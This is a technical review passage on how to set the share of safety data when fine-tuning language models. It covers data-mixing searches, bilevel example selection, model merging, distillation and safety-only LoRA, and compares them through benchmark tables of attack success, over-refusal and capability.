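In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), FastMix's saving comes almost entirely from training one proxy model instead of the 64 that RegMix trains. Each RegMix proxy took about 1.8 GPU-hours, and a FastMix run takes slightly longer. At $2 per GPU-hour, the search would cost about $4 with FastMix and more than $230 with RegMix.

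The difference in quality is less certain. RegMix had only an eighth of the proxy runs it used for pretraining, because the researchers' cluster couldn't train hundreds of 1.5B models. One of the four SFT benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so each additional correct answer raises the four-benchmark average by 0.8 points. Still, the mix did well in code and science even though the search targeted only two mathematics benchmarks, which is encouraging.

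Tan and colleagues name no safety dataset among their SFT sources. Safety data could cause problems because FastMix considers only the next training step, and a safety gradient shrinks as the model learns to refuse. If that gradient shrank to a tenth of the length it had in the earlier example, the dot products with equal validation weights would be about −0.03 for safety and 0.49 for general data. FastMix would quickly cut the safety share, then perhaps raise it again if the model began to forget its refusals.

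The method outputs the mixing weights from the end of the run, whereas DoReMi, an older method, averages them over the whole run. The developer then uses the final weights from the start of a new run, where they might be enough to maintain refusals but not to teach them. Tan and colleagues saw the importance of different sources change during training, and the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) concludes that one fixed mix is unlikely to be best throughout pretraining.

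They also give advice from industrial use. Proxy models with fewer than 0.5 billion parameters gave very noisy results. A penalty meant to keep the mix from concentrating on a few sources worked on clean academic data but not reliably elsewhere, so they recommend a strict limit on how often training can repeat a source, such as three times. The method also failed in pretraining when the validation examples were much shorter than the training text, because their gradients differed too much. Short refusals could cause a similar problem in a mix with long answers, though nobody seems to have tested this.

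### Ranking individual examples

Bilevel optimization can also choose examples within a dataset. In *SEAL*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) used it to protect a safe model from harmful examples hidden in new fine-tuning data. The developer supplies a trusted set of safe examples and a candidate set that may contain unsafe ones. The method learns a weight for each candidate example so that a model trained on the weighted candidates has a low loss on the trusted set.

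Solving this exactly would require training a new model after every change in the weights. Shen and colleagues train two copies together instead. One learns from both the trusted and the candidate examples, and the other learns only from the candidates. If $\theta$ and $\hat\theta$ are the parameters of the two copies, the score $\omega$ that determines the weight $\sigma_j$ of candidate $z_j$ changes as follows:

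$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - a\,\big[\ell(\theta; z_j) - \ell(\hat\theta; z_j)\big]\nabla\sigma_j(\omega)$$

$\ell$ is the loss on one example and $a$ is the step size. Suppose a candidate explains how to steal a car. The copy that also trains on safe replies will probably fit this answer less well than the other copy, so the difference in brackets is positive and the example's weight falls. After training, the developer ranks the candidates by weight and keeps a chosen percentage.

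The experiments used a version that needs less compute because it omits the second copy. This version assumes that a large enough model could fit every candidate example perfectly, which makes $\ell(\hat\theta; z_j)$ zero. The update then depends only on how badly the remaining copy fits the example. An unsafe answer should still get a lower weight, but so might an unusually difficult mathematics problem.

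Shen and colleagues tested SEAL on about 90,000 ordinary examples mixed with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones and kept the top-ranked 80%. That cutoff nearly matches the share of ordinary examples, which a developer with an unlabeled dataset would not know. On a set of harmful prompts, GPT-4 preferred the answers of a Llama 3 8B model trained on the selected examples to those of a model trained on all of them 69.29% of the time. Unlike an attack success rate, this win rate doesn't measure how many answers were harmful.

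The benefit of ranking depended heavily on the percentage of data kept. When the researchers kept 80% of the data for another model, Merlinite 7B, SEAL improved its safety score by 15.7 or 19.1 points, depending on which smaller model did the ranking, compared with 5.0 points for a random 80%. When they kept only 20%, SEAL improved the score by about 14 points and random selection by 15.2, so doing less fine-tuning protected the model as well as careful selection did. Ranking took 14 to 20 hours, compared with 16 hours for ordinary fine-tuning on all the data, but the developer can reuse the selected examples for other models.

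*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) adapted SEAL for medical chatbots. It found that SEAL could put too much weight on a small share of the examples, which can leave many others with weights too close to zero to rank reliably. On SEAL's original data, the top 5% of examples had 42% of the weight. A penalty for uneven weights reduced this to 13%.

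They then ranked 25,000 medical answers. The trusted set was another 25,000 answers that clinicians had reviewed. The candidates were 20,000 answers that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had revised for safety and 5,000 original answers that it had rated as high-risk. Each selection method again kept 80%. Llama 3.1 8B gave safe replies to 69.31% of patients' questions after training on the answers their method selected, compared with 64.67% for SEAL and 62.88% for random selection. The results for Qwen3 8B were 85.62%, 82.62% and 81.76%, respectively.

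After ranking the answers, Shi and colleagues still had to decide how much of the final training should use them. They combined the selected answers with the clinician-reviewed ones to form the safer group, and added 50,000 unscreened medical examples as task data. The safety weight $\rho$ is the probability of drawing each training example from the safer group. It is equivalent to a safety share, although the safer group consists of careful medical answers and not mainly refusals. They chose $\rho$ by hand, trying five values with the same number of training steps for each. The table gives the percentage of safe replies and a health score, which measures the quality of medical answers.

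| Safety weight $\rho$ | Llama 3.1 8B: safe replies | Health score | Qwen3 8B: safe replies | Health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.98 | 19.94 | 69.74 | 33.46 |
| 0.25 | 42.71 | 20.51 | 71.89 | 33.89 |
| 0.50 | 55.58 | 21.28 | 78.54 | 34.20 |
| 0.75 | 64.16 | 20.10 | 82.62 | 33.19 |
| 1 | 74.68 | 19.80 | 86.27 | 33.02 |

Safety and medical quality both improved as the value rose to 0.5. Above that, the developer had to choose between them. Going from 0.5 to 1 raised Llama's safety score by 19.1 points and lowered its medical quality score by 1.5, which looks like a worthwhile trade for a chatbot that advises patients. However, neither score measures needless refusals separately. The scan also took little compute. One complete run, including ranking, took 7.3 GPU-hours for Llama, so five would take less than 37.

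Similar methods also leave a proportion for the developer to set. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) weights examples so that the dataset becomes more like a safe reference set and less like a harmful one, then keeps a chosen number of the highest-ranked examples. These methods are useful for removing bad examples, but they don't determine how many good safety examples to combine with good general ones.

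*Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) comes closer by learning weights for whole groups of examples from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which contains preferred and rejected replies. A successful method should lower the validation loss by giving the preferred group more weight. This again tests whether the method can detect worse data rather than balance two kinds of useful data.

### Is loss a good stand-in for safety?

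Li, Liu and Xing included safety data in one experiment. They applied their formula to Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection from the Allen Institute for AI, which they divided into six skills. The results for Llama 3.1 70B show that loss and behaviour can be only loosely connected. The shares here are by tokens, not examples.

| | Original mix | Fitted mix |
|---|---|---|
| Safety share | 4.65% | 25.25% |
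| Perplexity on safety data | 2.214 | 2.231 |
| Safety benchmark score | 47.4 | 52.7 |
| Share of precise instructions | 2.05% | 15.63% |
| Perplexity on precise instructions | 2.167 | 2.056 |
| Score for following precise instructions | 65.3 | 51.2 |

The fitted mix had more than five times as much safety data, but perplexity on safety examples became slightly worse. The safety score improved anyway. The model became much worse at following precise instructions, such as a request for an answer in exactly three paragraphs, even though perplexity on them improved. Li, Liu and Xing suspect that the model overfitted because they had to repeat the small set of precise instructions many times.

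In another experiment, they reweighted a version of the Orca collection. The fitted mix gave the 70B model the lowest average perplexity of the four mixes they compared, but the model scored 44.3 on safety, compared with 51.1 for the original mix. They attribute such mismatches between perplexity and test scores to differences between the validation data and the final tests.

The safety score in these experiments averages results on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Neither measures refusal, so a model could do well on both and still give instructions for making a weapon. The experiments therefore can't show whether a low validation loss predicts a low attack success rate or few needless refusals.

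There is a simple reason to expect a weak connection. Validation loss averages over every token of a reference reply, but the first few tokens often decide whether the model refuses. Suppose a refusal is 50 tokens long, and the model refuses whenever it produces the first of them. If training raises the probability of that token from 40% to 90%, the refusal rate more than doubles. With the other tokens unchanged, the average loss falls by only

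$$\frac{\ln(0.9/0.4)}{50} \approx 0.016$$

and perplexity falls by about 1.6%. That is smaller than the average per-domain gap between the fitted mixes and the best grid results. A mix that looks nearly optimal by perplexity could therefore be much less safe than another. Loss can also be too high for an irrelevant reason, such as when a model refuses clearly but in different words from the reference.

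A model with a low loss on refusals can still over-refuse, so the validation data would also need borderline requests with helpful answers, and the developer would have to decide how much weight to give them. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) adds that measures of harmfulness and refusal can move in opposite directions, and that judgments of safety become unreliable when fine-tuning makes a model's replies incoherent. A single number is therefore unlikely to represent harmfulness, over-refusal and coherence together.

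FastMix can't simply use attack success in place of loss, because its update needs a gradient and a judge's verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't provide one. Tan and colleagues tried estimating gradients by making small changes and measuring the effect on such scores, but the search rarely converged. A small change in the weights usually leaves every verdict the same.

A second curve could connect loss to behaviour. Li, Gu and Zhang predict a model's accuracy on benchmark $b$ from its losses on many validation sets, which they collect in a vector $\mathbf{L}$:

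$$\text{Acc}_b = C_b + \frac{A_b}{1+\exp(\mathbf{k}_b\cdot\mathbf{L}+B_b)}$$

The formula allows accuracy to change sharply over a narrow range of loss, and a refusal rate might behave the same way. It closely predicted scores on 14 benchmarks, but required more than 200 validation sets to do so. The researchers can test the model at several stages of each training run, so one run can supply many data points. They then choose a mix to maximize a weighted sum of the predicted scores, with weights set by the user.

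They developed this method for pretraining and the stage that follows it. For safety fine-tuning, a developer could try replacing the benchmark scores with rates of harmful answers and needless refusals.

It would be simpler to fit a RegMix-style regression directly to those rates. The regression can use any measure because it needs only a score for each mix, not a gradient. No mixing law fitted to attack success or over-refusal seems to have been published yet. Recent safety studies, such as the one by Menezes and colleagues, still compare mixes by testing the trained models' replies. Li and colleagues, who built the LIS dataset, used one language model to judge harmful answers and another to judge needless refusals for every mix they tried.

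Fitting a curve to such results could help even without reducing the number of runs. In the Manacá scan, the rise in over-refusal at 60% general data came from two replies. A smooth curve fitted to all six points would estimate each rate from the replies in every run, so two odd replies would have less influence on the choice of mix. The developer would still need to check the chosen mix with a full-size run and new prompts, especially if the curve was too simple to show a real bend.

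## Merging separately trained models instead of mixing data

Model merging combines the weights of separately trained models into one model without further training. A developer can train one copy of a model on safety data and another on general data, then blend the two. The proportion of each still matters, but the developer can choose it after training, and trying another blend takes only some arithmetic and a round of tests.

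### How merging works

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the starting model, $\theta_s$ those of the copy trained on safety data and $\theta_u$ those of the copy trained on general data. Linear averaging gives

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_s + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_u$$

where the safety weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Because both copies began at $\theta_0$, this is the same as

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \alpha(\theta_s-\theta_0) + (1-\alpha)(\theta_u-\theta_0)$$

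Researchers call the differences in brackets task vectors. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the merged model gets half of each copy's task vector. A related method, task arithmetic, adds task vectors with coefficients that don't have to sum to 1.

Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) moves along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_u + \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_s$$

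Here $\Omega$ is the angle between the two weight vectors and $t$ plays the role of $\alpha$. Following the arc preserves the vector's length, while following a straight line shortens it. The difference is usually tiny for two copies of the same model. At an angle of 5 degrees, the vector at the midpoint of the straight line is 0.1% shorter.

TIES discards the small changes in each task vector. For each weight, it then sums the remaining changes across the models to determine whether the net change is an increase or a decrease, and averages only the changes in that direction. DARE-TIES first drops some of the changes at random.

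Averaging works at all only because the copies share a starting point. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a standard bound for an equal average $\bar\theta$:

$$L(\bar\theta) - \tfrac12\big[L(\theta_s)+L(\theta_u)\big] \le \frac{q}{8}\,\lVert\theta_s-\theta_u\rVert^2$$

where $q$ limits how sharply the loss $L$ can curve. Copies that have moved less from $\theta_0$ are closer together, so the bound is tighter. But it only guarantees that the merged model is not much worse than the average of the two. If the general copy answers most harmful requests, a merge that lands halfway between the copies is still unsafe.

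### Merging compared with one mix

The first large comparison favoured merging. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) started with Aya 23 8B, a multilingual Cohere model without safety training. They trained copies on general data, on safety data and on a mix with about 15% safety data, all in six languages, then merged the general and safety copies. The table compares each new model with the starting model, giving the percentage reduction in harmful answers and the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the new model's answer.

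| Model | SFT: harm reduction | SFT: win rate | DPO: harm reduction | DPO: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 41.4 | 70.0 | 39.2 | 70.7 |
| 15% safety mix | 56.6 | 67.4 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| Safety data only | 64.4 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Linear merge | 49.1 | 76.0 | 48.6 | 75.0 |
| SLERP merge | 58.2 | 72.6 | 57.8 | 78.0 |
| TIES merge | 45.2 | 74.9 | 65.1 | 63.6 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 56.1 | 70.0 | 55.9 | 78.5 |

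With DPO, the SLERP merge beat the model trained on mixed data by 3.1 points in harm reduction and 7.0 points in win rate. With SFT, all four merges had a higher win rate than the mixed-data model, but three of them were less safe.

The comparison was uneven, though. Aakanksha and colleagues searched exhaustively over five blend values for the merges, but they report only one data mix between 0% and 100% safety data. A 25% or 40% mix might have done as well as SLERP.

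With DPO, the mix was a particularly weak baseline. The model trained only on safety data beat it and the TIES merge on both measures. A developer using this table would be choosing between that model and the SLERP merge, which had a win rate 3 points higher but reduced harm by 10 points less.

SLERP's advantage over linear averaging may also come largely from letting the blend vary with depth, rather than from following an arc. The researchers allowed this variation for every method except linear averaging, so early layers could come mostly from one model and late layers mostly from the other. This makes the merge more flexible but enlarges the search. For example, choosing one of five values at each of three depths gives 125 possible blends.

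Results also differed widely between languages, which the averages don't show. After DPO, SLERP reduced harmful answers in Hindi by 61.1%, compared with 42.7% for the mix. In English, the mix reduced them by 68.8% and SLERP by 56.1%, so the mix would have been better for a company with mostly English-speaking users.

The order of merging and DPO also affects the results. When Aakanksha and colleagues merged the SFT models first and ran DPO afterwards, harm reduction rose from 57.8% to 61.2%, but the win rate fell from 78.0% to 74.0%.

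### What merging saves

With $k$ sources of data, merging takes $k$ training runs however many blends the developer tries. For one round of testing and one seed, the cost is

$$C = kT + M(G+J)$$

where $M$ is now the number of blends, and $T$, $G$ and $J$ are again the costs of training one model, generating its test answers and judging them. Searching over mixes costs $M(T+G+J)$.

How much merging saves depends on how long training takes compared with testing. At the speeds Zhao and colleagues reported for Qwen3 4B, training and testing 11 mixes would take 27.5 to 38.5 hours. Training two models and testing 11 merges of them would take 14 to 25 hours, a saving of between a third and a half. For the 32B version of Olmo 3, merging would cut the cost of training from about $200,000 to $37,000.

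Merging saves more training over repeated rounds of adversarial testing, because the developer can respond to new attacks by retraining only the safety copy and reusing the general one. The best blend of the two may have changed, so the developer still has to rerun the tests.

### A fairer comparison

In another paper with the main title *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave mixing a better chance by comparing merging methods with three ways of mixing or selecting the data. They used DPO to make Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B more helpful, honest and harmless, and scored each method by its average percentage improvement across these three goals. The best of the three data methods was Hummer, which measures how much preference datasets conflict.

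| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best data mix (Hummer) | 10.16 | 1.53 |
| Linear average | 7.39 | 0.04 |
| TIES | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| TSVM | 13.00 | 2.45 |
| RESM | 14.97 | 3.36 |

Only four of the 13 merging methods beat the best mix on Llama, and only four did on Mistral. Only TSVM and RESM did so on both. TSVM breaks each layer's change into its main directions and adjusts them so that directions from different models overlap less. RESM, which Yang and colleagues developed, also reduces the influence of small, noisy changes and keeps a different number of directions in each layer. Merging can therefore beat a well-chosen mix, but most of the simple methods did not.

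RESM's gain on Llama came mainly from fewer needless refusals. Yang and colleagues scored harmlessness as the average of SALAD-Bench and OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. RESM raised the OR-Bench score from 26.97 to 69.27, while the SALAD-Bench score fell from 91.16 to 89.92. The best mix scored 50.11 on OR-Bench and 92.10 on SALAD-Bench. RESM needlessly refused much less often than the mix but was slightly less safe, so a developer who cared mainly about harmful answers could prefer the mix. On Mistral, RESM beat the mix on both tests.

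### How a merge can lose safety

Merging several models weakens refusals. An equal average of five specialists, for example, shrinks the safety model's weight changes to a fifth of their size. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports that simple averaging produced models that refused at most 25% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, even with 4 billion weights. TIES reached 68.5%, but only when the specialists trained for three times the reference length, which makes the length of each specialist's training another setting to search over. TIES may do better because safety training concentrates its changes in relatively few weights, which TIES would keep and averaging would shrink.

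Merging can also preserve refusals but lose another skill. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) merged two copies of Google's Gemma 3 1B, one trained to refuse harmful prompts and the other to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. All four merging methods it tested kept the refusals but largely destroyed the ability to classify. Training had changed the refusal model four to five times as much as the classifier in each layer, so a merge that gave both models equal weight still favored the refusal model.

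Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, blame two problems for the loss of safety in merged models. Methods such as TIES judge a weight's importance by how much it changed, which can miss weights that matter for safety. Models trained for different tasks also push some of the same weights in conflicting directions. LED-Merging tackles these problems in three steps:

1. For each task, it estimates the importance of every weight $\theta_j$ in both the starting model and the specialist. The score is the average of $\lvert\theta_j\,\partial L/\partial\theta_j\rvert$ over a set of examples, which approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero.
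2. It keeps the weights that score highly in both models.
3. It drops any weight that is important for more than one task, then adds the remaining changes to the starting model.

The results were good for code and poor for mathematics. The HarmBench and SORRY-Bench columns give attack success rates, where lower is safer. MBPP tests programming.

| Llama 3 8B model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MBPP |
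|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct (safety-trained) | 21.50 | 18.67 | 81.05 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics specialist | 42.00 | 50.60 | 79.00 | – |
| Code specialist | 61.25 | 90.40 | – | 33.60 |
| LED: Instruct + code | 14.75 | 10.22 | – | 47.20 |
| LED: Instruct + mathematics | 21.00 | 11.33 | 49.89 | – |
| LED: all three | 20.75 | 10.44 | 52.39 | 44.60 |

Merging the Instruct model with the code specialist produced a model that was safer than either and better at MBPP. A simpler method, Model Stock, came close, scoring 17.25% on HarmBench and 47.00 on MBPP. Merging Instruct with the mathematics specialist cut the GSM8K score to 49.89, far below either original model's score. A developer who wanted a safe model for school mathematics would have done better to keep the Instruct model.

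On Mistral 7B, LED-Merging lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench from 54.75% to 16.00%. The merged model scored 50.34 on GSM8K, barely above the safety-trained model's 50.19 and far below the mathematics specialist's 75.36. Ma and colleagues used a grid search to choose how many weights to keep from each model. Their main comparison doesn't test for over-refusal, so a very cautious model could look better than it was.

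### Repairing only some layers

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) is a method for restoring a safe model's refusals after fine-tuning on a new task has weakened them. It trains two small LoRA adapters for the same model, one on the task and one on safety data, then merges them only in layers where the task training seems to have moved the model in an unsafe direction.

To find those layers, they compare a safety-trained model with its untrained base version. For layer $i$, the difference between the two sets of weights is

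$$V_i = W_i^{\text{aligned}} - W_i^{\text{base}}$$

They project the task's change, $\Delta W_i^{\text{task}}$, onto the directions in $V_i$ and measure how much the projection resembles the original change:

$$\rho_i = \cos\big(\Delta W_i^{\text{task}},\, C_i\,\Delta W_i^{\text{task}}\big), \qquad C_i = \frac{V_iV_i^{\top}}{\lVert V_i\rVert_F}$$

If $\rho_i$ is below a threshold $\tau$, they replace the task's change with $\alpha\,\Delta W_i^{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_i^{\text{safety}}$. Otherwise, they leave the layer alone.

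The table compares SafeMERGE with adding safety examples to the task data, for models trained on GSM8K. DirectHarm scores are the percentage of answers to harmful requests that were unsafe.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: GSM8K | DirectHarm | Qwen2.5 7B: GSM8K | DirectHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task data only | 78.24 | 28.30 | 77.00 | 22.10 |
| Safety data mixed in | 77.40 | 12.50 | 77.80 | 12.50 |
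| SafeMERGE | 78.50 | 8.80 | 78.40 | 10.10 |

SafeMERGE was safer than mixing in both cases, with slightly better accuracy. On Llama 2, the two methods tied on DirectHarm at 7.50%.

The developer has to choose the threshold, the blend and the amount of safety data rather than a safety share. Djuhera and colleagues found that the best threshold was usually between 0.6 and 0.8, so the search is short, and merging needs no GPU. The same safety addition also works for several tasks. They chose this addition by training on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 safety examples and keeping the least harmful version. That rule doesn't account for needless refusals, and none of the tests in their main comparison was designed to measure them.

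### Using merged models to choose a data mix

Merged models can also help developers choose which data mix to train on. Earlier methods for predicting the best mix, such as RegMix, train a proxy model for each mix they try. With merging, the developer trains one model per data source and blends them to approximate a model trained on any mix of those sources.

The reasoning starts with small training steps. Suppose training runs for $T$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, and let $g_s$ and $g_u$ be the gradients of the safety and general losses at the start. A model trained on a mix with safety share $s$ ends up at approximately

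$$\theta_{\text{mix}} \approx \theta_0 - \eta T\,\big[s\,g_s + (1-s)\,g_u\big]$$

Training the two models separately and merging them with a safety weight of $s$ gives the same expression. The results differ because gradients change as the weights move. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, work out the next term for any number of sources. For two, it simplifies to

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} - \theta_{\text{merged}} \approx -\tfrac12(\eta T)^2\,s(1-s)\,(H_s-H_u)(g_s-g_u)$$

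where $H_s$ and $H_u$ describe how the two gradients change as the weights move. Doubling the length of training makes this error about four times as large. The error also grows when the two kinds of data pull the weights in different directions, which is common for refusals and helpful answers.

The error is a bigger problem when the safety share $s$ is small. The safety data's own contribution to the weights is proportional to $s$, so the error relative to that contribution is proportional to $1-s$, which is 0.5 for an even mix and 0.9 for a 10% safety share.

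Measurements from pretraining fit this analysis. To test its own method, DeMix, *Decouple Searching from Training* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared merged models with models trained on actual mixes of mathematics and code. After 2 billion training tokens, the merged models' scores averaged 104% of the mixed-data models' scores in mathematics and 97% in code. After 50 billion, they averaged 79% and 75%. The merged models fell furthest short on the subject that made up less of the mix. With 20% code, the merged model scored 14.31 on programming and the mixed-data model 27.44, while with 80% code they scored 33.19 and 32.98.

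If refusals behave like code, a merged model used as a proxy would make a small share of safety data look less effective than it is. A developer who relied on the proxy might then use too much safety data.

An inaccurate proxy can still be useful if it ranks mixes correctly. MergeMix trains four specialists on at most 5 billion tokens each and tests 40 blends of them. It fits a regression to the scores, then uses the proportions of the blend with the best predicted score as the data mix for the real model. Wang and colleagues also trained models in full on 12 mixes, and the rank correlation between predicted and real overall scores was 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. The chosen mix gave an average score of 58.4, compared with 57.9 for a mix engineers had tuned by hand.

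Wang and colleagues estimate that merging takes 100 times fewer training tokens than manual search, because their specialist models used 20 billion tokens and the manual search used 2 trillion. Most of that reduction comes from shorter training, since each specialist trained on a fortieth as much data as each manual run. Merging itself accounts for only a factor of 2.5, because it required four specialists instead of ten runs. The estimate leaves out testing.

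DeMix ranked mixes about as well as trained proxies did while using about a sixth as many tokens (212 billion instead of 1,344 billion). Its rank correlation was 0.81 over all mixes but only 0.59 among the best quarter, where the choice matters most. With DeMix, Li and colleagues found a better final mix by testing 224 blends than by testing 448, probably because the larger search fitted noise in the scores.

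Neither study aimed to improve safety. MergeMix was tested on mathematics, code, knowledge, language and reasoning, and DeMix on general ability, code and mathematics. But both methods work with any test score, so a developer could use attack success and over-refusal rates instead of loss. Merging would save less in safety fine-tuning, where testing often takes as long as training. In DeMix, one round of testing took only 0.3 GPU-hours, while training even a small proxy took 46.

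DeMix also needed general data in each specialist's training. Reducing its share from 50% to zero lowered the rank correlation from 0.79 to 0.65. A safety specialist might need general data too, and the developer would then have to choose a proportion before merging.

### Distilling specialists into one model

Several 2026 technical reports describe another way to combine specialists, called on-policy distillation. A student model writes an answer, and the specialist for that kind of prompt acts as its teacher. In the version that *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes, each token gets the score

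$$A = \log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}}{p_{\text{student}}}$$

where $p_{\text{teacher}}$ and $p_{\text{student}}$ are the probabilities that the two models give to that token. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely. If the student gives a 20% probability to the first word of a refusal and the teacher gives it 60%, the score is about 1.1, so the student learns to refuse more often.

Distillation requires more training than merging, but it can preserve more of what the specialists learned. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) added the changes from a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist to one 7B model. The merged model did worse than the mathematics specialist on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) notes that developers can use either method when the specialists come from the same base model.

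Most of these systems combine abilities other than safety. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) lists teachers for code, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) trains separate teachers for reasoning and for agentic tasks, in which the model acts through tools, because training on both kinds of task at once can create conflicts. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a system with seven specialists.

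The American company Reflection released Beam, a model with 501 billion weights, in November 2026. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers trained an agentic expert and an alignment expert separately, then distilled both into one model. The alignment expert covers safety, helpfulness and conversation. The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

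Separate training keeps agentic tasks from interfering with refusals while the experts are learning. But the alignment expert has to learn both safety and helpfulness, so its developers still need to balance the two in its training. They also have to decide what share of the student's prompts to send to each expert.

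## Training a small add-on on safety data alone

Merging lets a developer choose the proportion of safety data after training. Mou and colleagues instead propose training a small LoRA add-on on refusals alone, without general data and with the original weights frozen. On four chat models, this made jailbreaks much less successful, with little loss of general ability. However, they didn't measure how often the models refused harmless requests, and two later projects that taught refusals with LoRA had to use other data to limit such refusals.

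### How the add-on works

In practice, LoRA scales its addition to the frozen weights $W$ by a multiplier, $\alpha/r$, which controls how strongly the add-on acts:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Mou and colleagues set the constant $\alpha$ to 16 and mostly used rank $r = 8$, which gives a multiplier of 2. They trained on the same 4,000 jailbreak requests with safe replies that they used in their full-parameter experiments.

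The simplest case, rank 1, shows why this might do little damage. $B$ is then a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a$, and the add-on changes the matrix's output for an input $x$ by

$$\Delta W x = \alpha\, b\,(a \cdot x)$$

The number $a \cdot x$ measures how much of one pattern the input $x$ contains, and $b$ is the change that pattern triggers. If $a$ responds to signs of a harmful request, $a \cdot x$ is near zero for an algebra problem, and the model handles the problem almost as before. A rank-8 add-on has eight pairs of $a$ and $b$, whereas full-parameter training can change the response to thousands of patterns at once.

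LoRA isn't guaranteed to learn the right pattern, though. If every training example is a refusal, an add-on that refuses any prompt containing the words "how do I" can also lower the loss.

### Results on chat models

The first three columns of scores are attack success rates in per cent, where lower is safer. In the other four, higher is better.

| Model | LoRA training | WildJailbreak | SG-Bench | SALAD-Bench | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH | HumanEval |
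|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 40.05 | 36.63 | 34.46 | 7.65 | 70.43 | 71.2 | 80.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SFT | 7.80 | 0.85 | 1.24 | 7.64 | 69.47 | 70.2 | 81.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DPO | 29.40 | 15.11 | 15.80 | 7.71 | 70.20 | 71.6 | 81.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.30 | 10.82 | 24.62 | 7.43 | 54.48 | 45.8 | 68.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 7.31 | 53.49 | 45.6 | 68.40 |
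| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 11.15 | 3.41 | 14.78 | 7.58 | 54.40 | 46.2 | 67.79 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 56.70 | 60.55 | 43.14 | 6.55 | 56.81 | 10.0 | 40.24 |
| Mistral 7B | SFT | 7.15 | 0.06 | 1.12 | 6.20 | 53.36 | 12.6 | 40.21 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 40.00 | 18.91 | 24.84 | 6.53 | 55.12 | 11.8 | 38.49 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 29.55 | 13.30 | 22.86 | 8.17 | 75.49 | 74.8 | 81.22 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | SFT | 6.10 | 1.09 | 1.16 | 7.97 | 73.25 | 71.0 | 80.36 |
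| Qwen2.5 14B | DPO | 17.40 | 3.15 | 3.61 | 8.37 | 75.25 | 74.0 | 82.36 |

Llama gave the best result. With LoRA SFT, its attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 18.30% to 0.45%, while its MMLU score fell only from 54.48 to 53.49. Full-parameter SFT on the same data had cut MMLU to 9.34. Most of that drop probably came from refusals. If so, LoRA helped on MMLU mainly because the model kept answering the questions.

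The other models' scores fell more. Mistral's MT-Bench score fell by 5.3% and its MMLU score by 6.1%. Qwen2.5 14B lost 3.8 points on MATH and 2.2 on MMLU, more than the 7B version lost on either benchmark.

DPO preserved general ability slightly better than SFT but gave much less protection. On SALAD-Bench, attacks on Llama succeeded 14.78% of the time after DPO, compared with 0.24% after SFT. Mou and colleagues found that DPO changed the weights much less than SFT did, which may explain both differences. The case for using LoRA on safety data alone therefore depends on training with SFT.

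### Would a better mix have won?

The main comparison was between LoRA and full-parameter training on a single mix with 25% safety data. LoRA with SFT was safer than full-parameter SFT on this mix in all three jailbreak tests for all four models. But Mou and colleagues didn't search for the best mix, so the comparison doesn't show that LoRA would do better than full-parameter training on that mix.

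Full-parameter SFT probably wouldn't have matched LoRA with a different share of the same general data. It gave Qwen2.5 7B a MATH score of 60.4 with no general data and 61.4 with the mix, so a share between the two would be unlikely to reach LoRA's 70.2. Adding more general data would have weakened safety further, and WildJailbreak attacks on the mix-trained model already succeeded about twice as often. The same reasoning applies to Llama, whose mix-trained version beat the LoRA version only on MMLU.

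Better general data, such as answers that each model had written itself, might have made a stronger rival.

Mou and colleagues also never trained LoRA on a mix of safety and general data, so their results can't show that general data is unnecessary. They do show that LoRA does less damage than full-parameter training on the same refusals. Adding a little general data might have prevented Mistral's losses, but then the developer would again have to choose a proportion.

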